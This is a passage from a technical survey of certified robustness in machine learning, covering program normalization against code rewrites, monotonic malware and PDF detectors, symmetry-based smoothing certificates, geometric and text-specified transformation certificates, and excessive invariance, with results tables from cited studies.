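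Gürel and colleagues give a demanding condition under which auxiliary models are guaranteed to help. Suppose half the inputs are attacked, and the main model classifies all the clean inputs correctly but only 5% of the attacked ones. With ten permissive and ten preventative models, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if α exceeds ε by about 0.62 on attacked inputs. Weaker models may also help, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the main model is already nearly perfect, the auxiliary models' mistakes can outweigh the small improvement they offer. In the road-sign tests, the rules lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy from 99.4% to 98.3%.

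Yang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that when the attacker controls many sensors, the rules can also favour the wrong answer by making it look more consistent than the right one. In the primate tests, the advantage over a single model at radius 0.5 fell from 35 points with 10% of the sensors attacked to 9 points with 50%. They note that no rule about broader categories can separate a gorilla from a chimpanzee once the gorilla sensor fails, because both are great apes. The hierarchical classifier has the same weakness when two signs are both round.

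## What can be proved when changes are limited in kind but not in size?

Most of the certificates so far cover every input within some distance of the original. For programs, distance is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Nobody inspects the bytes of a piece of malware before it runs, so its author can rewrite it as much as they like, provided it still works. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* describes attacks on a network that identifies who wrote a piece of code. The rewritten programs behaved as before, but the network's input vector changed by an average of 61% of its norm. A norm ball that large would probably contain many programs by other people.

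A defender can instead list the kinds of change the attacker can make and try to prove a property that holds however many of those changes the attacker makes.

### Chains of rewrites

Wang and colleagues define a "relational adversary", an attacker described by a relation, using the notation that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used for invariances. A pair (x, z) belongs to the relation if one permitted rewrite turns x into z. The perturbation set S(x) contains everything the attacker can reach from x in any number of rewrites.

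The relation defines a graph whose points are all possible programs, with an arrow from x to z for each pair (x, z) in the relation. Two programs are in the same connected component if a chain of arrows links them, whichever way the arrows run. A classifier is robust at every input in a component exactly when it gives all of them the same label. This is sufficient because arrows never leave the component, so the attacker can't change the label. It is also necessary, because if two programs in the component have different labels, some arrow in the chain between them joins two programs with different labels, and the attacker can turn one of these into the other in a single step.

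This suggests a defence that Wang and colleagues call normalize-and-predict. The developer picks one member of each component as its normal form. A function N replaces every input with the normal form of its component, both in training and in use. If the attacker can turn x into z, then N(z) = N(x), so the classifier receives the same input and returns the same label. This holds for any classifier and any number of rewrites. For example, if the attacker can swap "for" loops and "while" loops, a program with 20 loops has over a million variants (2²⁰), and N could replace them all with the one that has only "while" loops.

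The normal form is the most informative preserved attribute. Any attribute that no rewrite can change is constant on each component, so one can compute it from the normal form.

### What a normal form costs

Normalizing removes every difference that the rewrites can alter, including differences that help to predict the label. Suppose one component holds 60% of inputs, all labelled A, and another holds the other 40%, all labelled B. A classifier that normalizes its inputs can label all of them correctly. Now suppose the attacker learns one more rewrite, which turns a program in the first component into a program in the second. The components merge, and the classifier has to give every input the same label, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%.

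In general, the highest possible accuracy after normalizing is

sum over components C of [ max over labels l of the sum over x in C of μ(x) · Pr(y = l | x) ]

where μ(x) is the probability of drawing the input x. (Wang and colleagues' text defines the last factor as the probability that y ≠ l. This must be a slip, since the classifier would then choose the least likely label.)

This loss is unavoidable if the attacker can undo every rewrite. The attacker can then turn any member of a component into any other, so if a classifier uses two labels within a component, the attacker can make it misclassify every input there. The best choice is therefore to give each component a single label. Wang and colleagues prove that, in this case, normalizing and ideal adversarial training reach the same robust accuracy.

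Normalizing can reduce accuracy more than necessary when some rewrites are one-way. Suppose that x makes up 2% of inputs and the attacker can turn it into z₁ or z₂, which make up 49% each and which the attacker cannot change. All three have different labels. Normalizing limits accuracy to 49%, because the three inputs form one component and so get the same label. A classifier that gives z₁ and z₂ their own labels is right on 98% of inputs under attack and wrong only on x. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest normalizing the reversible rewrites and training adversarially against the rest.

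### Identifying the author of a program

They tested their defence on 1,632 C++ files, the solutions of 204 programmers to the same eight competition problems. The models learned from the solutions to seven problems and had to identify who wrote each solution to the eighth. The attacker could query the model and search through sequences of rewrites drawn from 42 kinds, such as changing loops, number types or printing commands. Their normalizer, FastNorm, covers 35 of the 42 kinds.

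| Rewrites the attacker uses | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Network with FastNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| The 35 that FastNorm covers | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% |
| All 42 | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% |
| The 7 that FastNorm does not cover | 21.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% |

Normalizing lowered clean accuracy by about ten points and raised accuracy under attack by far more. But the 71.5% is too high, because the search over all 42 rewrites missed better attacks. In the last row, the attack on the network with FastNorm starts from the normal form, which an attacker with all 42 rewrites can also reach. That attacker could therefore do everything the attacker in the last row did, so true robust accuracy against all 42 is at most 49.9%.

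The comparison with adversarial training is also not clear-cut, because Wang and colleagues trained against a much weaker search than the full one. They did this because producing one adversarial program takes minutes. The resulting network had about 60% accuracy against the weaker search and 25.1% against the full one. Training still took more than 20 days, while normalizing the whole dataset took less than 12 hours. The experiment is good evidence that normalizing is faster, but their theorem implies that unlimited adversarial training would do just as well against reversible rewrites.

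### Missing rewrites and forks

The guarantee covers only the rewrites on the developer's list. Wang and colleagues left out renaming functions and variables because normalizing names would hide too much about the author. They also left out inlining, which moves a function's code to the places that call it, because it can break other files that use the function.

Training may help where normalizing would destroy too much information. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) tested models whose pretraining had taught them to represent a program and its rewritten copies similarly. Renaming and reordering attacks succeeded much less often against these models. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, 2026) used a similar method for clone detection, the task of recognizing that two pieces of code do the same thing. Accuracy on rewritten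 code rose by a median of 8.1 percentage points with no loss on the original code, but neither method comes with a proof of robustness.

A list may also look complete when it isn't. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) compared different ways of doing the same kind of rewrite, with the same number of edits in the same places, and found that they caused different errors. A normalizer that handles one way of rewriting a loop may miss another.

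The normal form is also a weak point, because finding it exactly means exploring a component whose size can grow exponentially with the number of rewrites. FastNorm instead applies any rewrite that lowers a total count of 16 code features, such as "for" loops and C-style printing commands. Each rewrite lowers the count by at least one, so the procedure always stops, but two variants of the same program may end up in different forms.

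Suppose, for example, that the attacker and the normalizer can both replace "ab" with "c" and "bc" with "d". A normalizer that tries the first rule first turns "abc" into "cc", but an attacker who applies the second rule turns it into "ad". No rule applies to either result, so the two strings have different normal forms even though they belong to the same component, and the classifier may give them different labels.

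This happened in the experiment, where the network's accuracy fell from 78.7% with no attack to 73.7% against the 35 covered rewrites. A true normal form would have kept accuracy the same. For at least 5% of the test programs, then, the attacker found a variant that FastNorm did not convert to the same form as the original. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026), which tested models that compare compiled functions, also reports that robustness depends heavily on design choices including normalization.

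### Constraints between columns of a table

Nishad and colleagues study constraints on tabular data, such as limits on debt-to-income ratios. These constraints determine which rows are valid, but not how an attacker can change one valid row into another. If the attacker can replace any valid row with any other, all valid rows form one component and only a constant classifier is robust. A certificate therefore needs a further limit, such as a column that the attacker cannot change.

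Nishad and colleagues give a procedure for learning constraints from data when nobody has written them down, but they offer no certificate. Learned constraints would be an unreliable basis for a proof, because a rule that holds in every row of a sample may still have valid exceptions.

### Attackers who can only add

Malware authors often prefer to add content because deleting something may break the program. They paste in harmless code until it outweighs the suspicious parts, much as spammers pad messages with innocent words.

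Normalizing does not help against this attacker. Adding the contents of file x to file z gives the same collection of features as adding z to x, so any two files belong to the same component. By the earlier proof, only a constant classifier is robust at every input. We can avoid this problem by protecting only the malicious label, since attackers want malicious files to pass as harmless and hardly anyone wants a harmless file to look malicious.

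A monotonic detector uses this asymmetry. Its score for "malicious" never falls when someone adds content. A file that scores above the detection threshold therefore stays above it whatever the attacker adds, so every detected file has a certificate against additions of any size. A harmless file has no such protection and may trigger an alarm after an addition.

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, also protect only one label, but against changes of any kind up to a limited size. In the simplest version, the score is a convex function, so its graph never falls below any of its tangent planes. If the score at x is 2, the threshold is 0 and the gradient at x has length 4, the score stays positive within an ℓ2 distance of 2/4 = 0.5. This guarantee covers small deletions, which a monotonic detector's does not, but an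 attacker who can add a whole library of harmless code will soon exceed that distance.

### Every robust detector is monotonic, in a sense

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that a detector is robust if it is monotonic, meaning its score never falls when a feature rises, and if none of the attacker's changes can lower any feature. The second condition fails for EMBER, a popular feature set for Windows programs. EMBER includes the proportion of each byte value in a file, and an attacker can lower one proportion by adding other bytes. When Gimenez and colleagues trained a monotonic network on EMBER, it resisted attacks on 71.5% of malicious files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

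Their second result is a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic function applied to suitably processed features. The published proof has a gap. They define a detector as robust if no attack can change its verdict from malicious to harmless, but the proof assumes that no attack can lower the score at all. If the threshold is 0.5 and an attack can lower a score from 0.9 to 0.6 but no further, the detector meets the definition but violates the assumption.

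The gap is easy to close by using the verdict, 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless, instead of the score. Robustness then means exactly that the verdict never falls. But the processed feature can now be the verdict itself, which the monotonic function only has to copy. The theorem is therefore correct but gives little guidance on how to build a detector, because finding the right feature this way requires already having a robust detector. It does imply that developers who consider only monotonic functions do not rule out any robust detector, as long as they are free to choose the features.

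### Learning what the attacker can do

ERDALT, by Gimenez and colleagues, is designed to learn those features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to the similar CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so neither count is safe in a monotonic detector that responds only to high values. But their sum stays the same. ERDALT puts a linear layer L in front of a monotonic network and trains L to find such combinations.

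Training pushes every entry of L(δ) to be zero or more, where δ is the change that one transformation makes to the features. A chain of n transformations changes the features by δ₁ + … + δₙ. Because L is linear, its output changes by L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ), which has no negative entry, so the score cannot fall.

The proof holds only if the developer knows every possible δ and training satisfies the condition for all of them. In practice, ERDALT is trained on a sample of attacks, and a new transformation can produce a δ for which L(δ) has a negative entry. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many δ, which is doubtful for byte proportions, because adding the same bytes changes the proportions more in a small file than in a large one. Gimenez and colleagues therefore claim only that ERDALT is empirically robust.

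For each detector, eight attacks were run on 200 malicious files that it had detected. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Files that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
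| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 hand-picked | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotonic trees | 40 hand-picked | 76.2% | 100% |
| Monotonic network | 40 hand-picked | 69.0% | 100% |

ERDALT detected malware slightly better than the ordinary network, but its AUC was 4.5 points lower than the gradient-boosted trees'. Adversarially trained trees and forests resisted about as many attacks as ERDALT, with AUCs of up to 97.6%. Adding adversarial training to ERDALT stopped every attack but lowered its AUC by another 7.5 points.

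Only the last two rows have a guarantee, and they have the lowest AUCs. The 40 features, such as the number of sections in a file, are hard to lower without the malware's source code. The guarantee therefore covers attacks by a criminal who bought the malware, but probably not attacks by the person who wrote it.

### The price of ignoring harmless content

A monotonic detector cannot count anything in a file as evidence that the file is harmless. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, the harmless app's score must be at least as high, so the detector cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one.

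Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced this drawback for Android apps. Each app is a set of text strings, such as permissions, web addresses and the names of functions it calls. Ordinary networks in effect add up a contribution from each string, so 100 harmless strings that contribute −0.1 each can offset a malicious string that contributes 5, bringing the sum down to −5. Their detector, MalSets, takes the maximum contribution for each of 200 internal quantities, and adding strings cannot lower a maximum. It then adds up the 200 maxima using non-negative weights. The part of the network that evaluates single strings needs no restriction.

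MalSets also uses a general text encoder, so it can evaluate strings that it never saw in training. Detectors for this task usually keep a fixed list of 10,000 strings. With such a list, 32% of malicious apps scored no higher than some harmless app was guaranteed to score. With all strings included, the share was 3%.

Herzog and colleagues trained malware detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 new labels, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

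| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Standard network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| Maximum over strings (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% |

An attacker who knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code got 96.5% to 100% of previously detected malware past the ordinary versions, but none past the monotonic ones. MalSets still lost nearly ten points, but performed as well as several ordinary detectors.

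MalSets' advantage over its ordinary version shrinks if analysts label some of the attacked apps and the ordinary version learns from them. With monthly updates, the ordinary version had an F1 of 36.7% against an attacker who stopped as soon as an app passed as harmless, and 30.3% against one who continued until the app was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling. MalSets had an F1 of 38.4% in both cases. Its guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious features, and Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are feasible.

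Monotonicity has a second benefit for detectors that watch a program while it runs. In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) scored logs of programs' actions. On complete logs, an ordinary network had an AUC of 99.9998% and the best monotonic one 99.4%, so the share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 2 in a million to about 6,200 in a million. But a detector that can stop a program at any moment acts on the highest score so far. By that measure, the ordinary network's AUC fell to 51%, hardly better than guessing, because it relied on later harmless actions to bring down high early scores. The monotonic network's AUC did not change, because its highest score is always its last.

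### Additions and deletions in PDF files

Attackers can delete content as well as add it. A PDF file has a tree structure, and *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measures a change by how many branches at the root it affects. Files in the paper's data have up to 42 of these branches. A change to only one branch can still be large, because inserting content in the pages branch can switch on any combination of 1,195 features.

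The researchers let each feature that the attacker could change range from 0 to 1, and computed bounds on the output of each layer of the network. If even the least malicious score within these bounds still classifies the file as malicious, no permitted change can hide it. They trained networks on the loss for this worst case together with the ordinary loss. The table shows the share of malicious test files with such a proof. The proofs for the monotonic model use monotonicity directly.

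| Model | Harmless files flagged | Delete in 1 branch | Insert in 1 branch | Delete in 2 branches | Insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 99.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Trained for one-branch changes | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Also trained for insertions anywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |

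The monotonic model has almost no protection against deletions, because removing suspicious content lowers its score. Protection against unlimited insertion also raises the false alarm rate, whether it comes from monotonicity or from training. A false alarm rate of 1.9% is more than 25 times that of the ordinary network, which matters when most files are harmless.

Training for provable robustness also made unrestricted attacks harder. When Chen and colleagues combined deletions with moving the malicious script to a different part of the file, every test file evaded the monotonic model after at most ten feature changes. The smallest evasion of the network trained for one-branch changes took 263 feature changes. The network in the last row still detected 44% of attacked files after three weeks of attacks.

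Attackers cannot change some features, called conserved features, without breaking the malware, so a defender can assume that these stay fixed. When Tong and colleagues barred their simulated attacker from changing conserved features during retraining, the share of malicious files still detected after an EvadeML attack rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013, and from 70% to 100% for its successor, Hidost. Detectors retrained against EvadeML withstood it about as well, but most fell to 0% against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features. The detectors retrained with conserved features withstood MalGAN every time, as monotonic detectors provably would have.

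Tong and colleagues built two detectors that used only conserved features. Neither worked well, although in theory such detectors should be the safest because the features they use cannot change. The first used eight of SL2013's features. It withstood every EvadeML attack, but it either missed too much malware or raised too many false alarms to be practical. The second used four features of a third detector, PDFRate, and missed every attacked file when the team disguised the names of PDF objects as hexadecimal codes. The team had also retrained PDFRate on all its features, with the conserved ones held fixed. That version had no guarantee but still caught 98% of the attacked files.

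## How does a model's symmetry extend what can be certified?

Normalizing protects a classifier only against rewrites on the developer's list, however many are applied, while a norm-ball certificate covers any kind of change that is small enough. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) combines the two guarantees for models that are exactly invariant to some transformations. If a model is invariant to rotation, for example, the certificate holds even when an attacker rotates an input by any angle and also makes a small change of any other kind.

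The data here are point clouds, which are lists of coordinates, such as the points in a laser scan or the positions of the atoms in a molecule. The distance between two clouds is the ℓ2 norm of all the coordinate changes taken together.

### Transformed copies of a certified ball

A group is a set of transformations that one can chain together and undo without leaving the set. The rotations of the plane form a group. Turning by 30 degrees and then by 45 is the same as turning by 75, turning by −30 undoes turning by 30, and turning by 0 changes nothing. The orbit of an L-shaped cloud under this group is the set of all its rotated copies.

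Suppose a model is invariant to a group of transformations and is certified to give the label A to every point cloud in a ball around the cloud X. If a transformation in the group turns a cloud Z in the ball into X′, then invariance guarantees that X′ gets the same label as Z, which is A. The certificate therefore extends to every transformed copy of the ball. This holds for any invariant model and any method of certifying the ball.

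To check whether the guarantee covers a particular X′, one finds the transformation that brings X′ closest to X and compares the remaining distance with the certified radius. For translations, this means removing the average shift. Suppose X consists of two points on a line, at 0 and 1, and the attacker moves them by 5 and 5.2. The norm of this change is √(25 + 27.04), or about 7.2. Removing the average shift of 5.1 leaves changes of −0.1 and 0.1, with a norm of about 0.14. A certificate of radius 0.5 therefore covers the altered cloud, although the original change is more than 14 times that radius.

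A standard matrix factorization gives the best rotation, and if the order of the points doesn't matter, a matching algorithm finds the best reordering efficiently. Nobody has an efficient exact method for finding the best translation, rotation and reordering together. But an imperfect alignment is safe to use, because any alignment that brings X′ within the radius is enough for the proof.

### When smoothing keeps the invariance

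The argument requires the certified classifier to be invariant. In randomized smoothing, that is the smoothed classifier, which may not be invariant even when the base classifier is.

Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that a smoothed classifier keeps its base classifier's invariance to translations, rotations, reflections and reorderings of the points, if the noise is Gaussian with the same σ on every coordinate. Such noise is distributed the same way in every direction, so rotating a point cloud and then adding noise gives the same distribution as adding noise and then rotating. Rotation doesn't change the base classifier's output, so the vote shares stay the same.

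Scaling is different because, for a base classifier that ignores size, doubling the size of a cloud while keeping the noise the same is equivalent to halving the noise on the original cloud. This may change the vote shares and the winning label.

### Restricting the worst case to invariant classifiers

The ordinary smoothing certificate must hold for the worst base classifier that fits the observed vote shares, and that classifier has a flat decision boundary. If the base classifier is known to be invariant, this worst case may be impossible. Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore search only among invariant classifiers. They replace each noisy cloud with one representative of its orbit, much like a normal form, and find the worst classifier of these representatives. The resulting certificate is tight, meaning it is the best one that the vote shares and the invariance allow.

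For translations, the tight certificate is no better than the orbit-based one. The worst-case classifier for a given change to the input has a flat boundary perpendicular to the centred change. The boundary's weights sum to zero along each axis, so this classifier is already translation-invariant and the developer cannot rule it out.

For rotations, the tight certificate is always stronger than the orbit-based one, except when X′ is a rotated copy of X. Suppose, for example, that X is a single point very close to the origin of the plane, σ = 0.5, and A gets 80% of the votes. If the decision boundary were flat, an attacker could change the label by moving the point 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. But a rotation-invariant classifier's output depends only on the point's distance from the origin. The worst such classifier returns A inside a circle of radius 0.90, which contains 80% of the noisy copies. The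 attacker has to move the point by 0.73 before half of the copies fall outside this circle. The orbit-based certificate cannot help here, because moving straight outwards involves no rotation.

The advantage shrinks as the cloud gets larger relative to the noise, since a large circle is almost flat at the scale of the noise. Real clouds are large compared with the noise. In Schuchardt and Günnemann's experiments, the average norm was 10.67 for MNIST clouds and 19.17 for clouds from ModelNet40, a set of 3D computer models, but accuracy stayed above 50% only for noise with σ up to about 0.25.

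They tested this with rotation- and translation-invariant versions of standard point-cloud networks, using σ = 0.1. They made random changes of length 0.1 to the test clouds and then rotated them. At 2 degrees, the ordinary certificate covered almost none of the altered clouds. This is expected, because turning an average MNIST cloud by 2 degrees moves it by about 0.37, while the 10,000 noisy copies they used can certify a distance of at most about 3.2σ, or 0.32. The orbit-based certificate covered about the same share of clouds at every angle. The tight certificate covered no altered cloud that the orbit-based one missed, and took 6.3 seconds to compute for each 3D cloud.

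Using translation invariance also helped against attacks that were not translations. When an attacker enlarged or shrank MNIST point clouds, with σ = 0.2, certificates that used only rotation invariance reached a distance of about 0.62, while those that also used translation invariance still covered some clouds at 0.8. Scaling a cloud whose centre is not at the origin also shifts it, and translation invariance removes the effect of that shift.

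### Tasks whose output should change with the input

Whether a certificate should cover all rotations depends on the task. A rotation-invariant distance makes sense for finding cell nuclei in an image but not for reading digits. Schuchardt and Günnemann, for example, had to merge the digits 6 and 9 into one class for their rotation-invariant models. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) therefore defines robustness by the symmetries of the task.

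Their definition also covers tasks where the right output changes with the input. For example, when a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, so a model that kept predicting the same forces would be wrong even though its output was perfectly stable.

Suppose an attacker changes x into a nearby x′ and then applies a transformation g from the task's group. To judge the model's new output, one first undoes g on it and then compares it with the original output. The prediction is robust if

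distance between f(x) and g⁻¹f(gx′) ≤ δ

for every x′ within ε of x and every g in the group. If the model f is equivariant to the same group, then f(gx′) = g f(x′), and g⁻¹f(gx′) is just f(x′). The transformation drops out, leaving the ordinary definition of robustness. A proof that small movements of atoms hardly affect the predicted forces therefore also covers the same movements followed by any rotation.

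Some older certificates therefore guarantee more than originally claimed. Graph neural networks label the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, and their predictions do not depend on how the nodes are numbered. A certificate against k added or deleted links thus also covers every graph that differs from the original by at most k links after renumbering. The proof does not require deciding whether two graphs are that similar, which is NP-hard.

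With randomized smoothing, the method for combining the outputs must also respect the symmetry. Taking the median of each coordinate separately does not work for rotations, because the result depends on the choice of axes. Schuchardt and colleagues instead use center smoothing, which returns the centre of the smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs, a point that rotates with the outputs.

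They tested this on force predictions for eight molecules. For movements of up to 2 femtometres, the average guaranteed limit on the change in force was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average error. Two femtometres is tens of thousands of times shorter than a chemical bond, so, as they note, the guarantee mainly concerns errors in measurement or in earlier simulation steps.

### Certifying a range of rotations

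Point clouds can be rotated exactly by any angle, but pixel images can be rotated exactly only by multiples of 90 degrees, which rearrange the pixels. After a 10-degree rotation, most positions on the new grid fall between the old pixels. Software usually fills them in with a weighted average of the four nearest pixel values (bilinear interpolation). A network designed to be rotation-equivariant may then be only approximately equivariant, and the theorems no longer apply.

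Most image classifiers are not designed to be rotation-invariant, but one can try to certify them for a limited range of rotations, such as 30 degrees either way. Even rotations within a narrow range can move an image far outside any certifiable norm ball, and so can other everyday changes. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8% with random brightness changes of up to 40%.

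In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues enclose all rotated versions of an image in a simpler set. Each pixel value follows a curve as the angle varies, and their system, DeepG, bounds this curve between two straight lines.

1. It samples some angles and finds the best line that lies below the curve at all of them. In their example, with angles φ from 0 to π/4, this line is 1.07 − 0.9φ.
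2. The line may still rise above the curve between the samples, so DeepG uses a limit on the curve's slope to bound how far. Here the bound is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
3. It lowers the line by the total, to 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is then below the curve at every angle.

DeepG finds an upper line in the same way. A separate verifier then tries to prove that every image between the lines gets the right label. The table shows the share of correctly classified images for which the proof succeeded, both with DeepG and with an earlier method that gives each pixel a fixed minimum and maximum.

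| Dataset and transformation | Fixed range per pixel | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30 degrees | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10 degrees | 28.4% | 87.8% |

The CIFAR-10 network classified only 71.2% of clean images correctly, so its certified accuracy was about 62.5%. The share of images that could be certified also depended on training. For shifts on MNIST, DeepG certified 12% of images for an ordinary network but 77% for one trained on both shifted images and pixel attacks.

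These proofs are deterministic but take a lot of computation. For a ResNet-18 with 558,000 units, the verifier took 1,652 seconds per image to handle rotations of up to 2 degrees. It certified 82.2% of the correctly classified images, but the training that made this possible left the network with a clean accuracy of 40.2%.

### Random rotations and interpolation error

Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) rotate the image by random angles instead of adding noise to its pixels, then choose the most common prediction. If rotating by β and then by γ were the same as rotating by β + γ, the usual formula would give a certified radius in degrees.

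Rotating an image twice does not give the same result as rotating it once by the total angle, because interpolation blurs the image a little each time. Fischer and colleagues bound the ℓ2 distance between the two results by E. Their base classifier is itself smoothed with pixel noise and has a certificate of radius E for each rotated copy. This inner certificate covers the interpolation error, and the outer vote over rotated copies covers the rotation. They set E by measuring the error on training images and adding a margin, so the guarantee holds with high probability for a typical image rather than for each particular one.

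Their method reached 97% certified accuracy on MNIST and 23% on ImageNet, but these figures include images whose certificates cover only part of the 30-degree range. The Restricted ImageNet in the table is a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Certified accuracy | Radius, lower quartile | Radius, median | Radius, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 38.2° | 44.9° | 54.1° |
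| CIFAR-10 | 56% | 6.8° | 25.4° | 30° |
| Restricted ImageNet | 73% | 12.2° | 30° | 30° |
| ImageNet | 23% | 1.9° | 16.2° | 26.3° |

The radii probably describe the images counted in the second column. If so, fewer than a quarter of the 23% on ImageNet, or less than 6% of all images, have a certificate for the full 30 degrees. Finding the worst interpolation error over all angles took too much computation for ImageNet-sized images, so Fischer and colleagues tried only ten random angles per image. They acknowledge that the ImageNet certificates therefore formally hold only against an attacker who picks the angle at random.

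Li and colleagues treat transformations differently depending on whether they compose. Changing brightness or contrast twice is equivalent to doing so once with a different setting, so it causes no interpolation error and smoothing over the setting works directly. The same is true of Gaussian blur, although drawing blur strengths from an exponential distribution gives better certificates than drawing them from a Gaussian distribution.

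For rotations, they sample many angles across the range and bound how far the image can move between neighbouring samples. They then use pixel noise to certify a ball around each sampled image, large enough to cover the rotations between samples. For example, if every rotated image is within 0.2 of a sampled one, certifying the same label within a radius of 0.2 around every sample covers the whole range. This gave 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

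That proof starts from the original image, but a classifier in use may receive one that an attacker has already rotated. For norm-ball attacks, a large enough certificate around the received image also covers the original. But rotating an interpolated image back does not recover the original, so a rotation certificate around the received image may not cover it. Fischer and colleagues solve this by computing, for each pixel, the range of values the unknown original could have had. On MNIST with rotations of up to 10 degrees, their classifier labelled 98% of attacked images correctly. For 76% of those, the method certified that the original would have got the same label.

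All of these certificates cover less than an orbit-based one. They hold only within the specified range, and most cover only the listed transformations, so an attacker who rotates an image by 5 degrees and also changes a few pixels may be outside the guarantee. But they work for classifiers that are not invariant, and a developer can exclude the half-turn that makes a 6 into a 9.

### Transformations described in words

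Unlike rotation, a change such as making a dumpling more triangular has no formula. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, specify such changes with text. They use CLIP, which converts images and texts into vectors of length 1, called embeddings, and labels images by their similarity to texts.

For a photograph of gyoza, a kind of Japanese dumpling, they take two prompts that differ only in the word "triangular". The two text embeddings define a plane. Yang and colleagues split the image's embedding into a part in this plane and a remainder, then turn the first part towards the "triangular" prompt by an angle φ and leave the remainder alone. At each φ, the gap between the scores of any two labels is

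A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C are constants that one can compute from the embeddings. Setting this to zero gives the exact angles at which the label can change. In the example, the label stays "gyoza" for 77% of the way and then becomes "samosa".

The certificate is exact and needs no sampling, but it covers only a path through embedding space. Applying it to photographs requires assuming that similarity to a text measures how triangular a gyoza looks, and that the embeddings of real gyoza stay close to the path as the gyoza become more triangular. Yang and colleagues allow the embeddings to deviate from the path by up to δ. The label is then certified as long as its score exceeds each other label's score by more than δ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings.

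Yang and colleagues do not estimate δ, which they define as a limit on the distance between any matching image and text, for real photographs, and it could be large. If a matching pair has a similarity of 0.3, as in the earlier CLIP labelling example, the distance between them is √(2 − 0.6), or about 1.18. Two labels with a similarity of 0.7 are about 0.77 apart, so the lead would have to exceed 0.92, whereas in that example it was 0.1. They acknowledge that the bound becomes conservative when image and text embeddings lie far apart.

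The evidence that photographs follow the path is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues ordered real photographs by some attribute, fitted a curve to their embeddings, and compared the share of the curve on which the label stays the same with the corresponding share of the path. For the shape of flowers, the two shares differed by 10.3 percentage points on average, compared with 23.5 for a baseline that draws a straight line between two images. For the viewpoint of aircraft photographs, the difference was 26.8 points, compared with 31.9 for the baseline. CLIP had ordered the photographs, so the comparison is not fully independent of the model. Several other differences were exactly zero, but Yang and colleagues note that this can happen when the label never changes along the fitted curve, which makes it weak evidence that the method finds the right point of change.

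## When does a certificate hold although the true label has changed?

A certified prediction can be right for the original input and wrong elsewhere in the certified ball. If someone redraws a handwritten 3 as a 5 without leaving the ball, the proof remains valid and the classifier still returns "3", which is now wrong. Researchers call this failure excessive invariance.

### Images that change while the output stays the same

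An ordinary network discards information at every layer, so many different images lead to the same output, but it is hard to work out which ones. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, avoided this problem by building a classifier that they could run backwards. It converts an image of d values into d other values without losing information. The classifier uses one of these values as the score for each label and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of the standard networks VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

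They then combined the scores of one image with the ignored values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first, so the network gave it the same probability as the first image for each of the 1,000 labels. This worked for almost any pair of images. They got a similar result with an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting the pixels of one image until its scores nearly matched those of another.

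They blame the usual training loss. Let y be the label, s the scores and n the ignored values, and let I(y; s) measure how much the scores reveal about the label. Because the network loses nothing,

I(y; image) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

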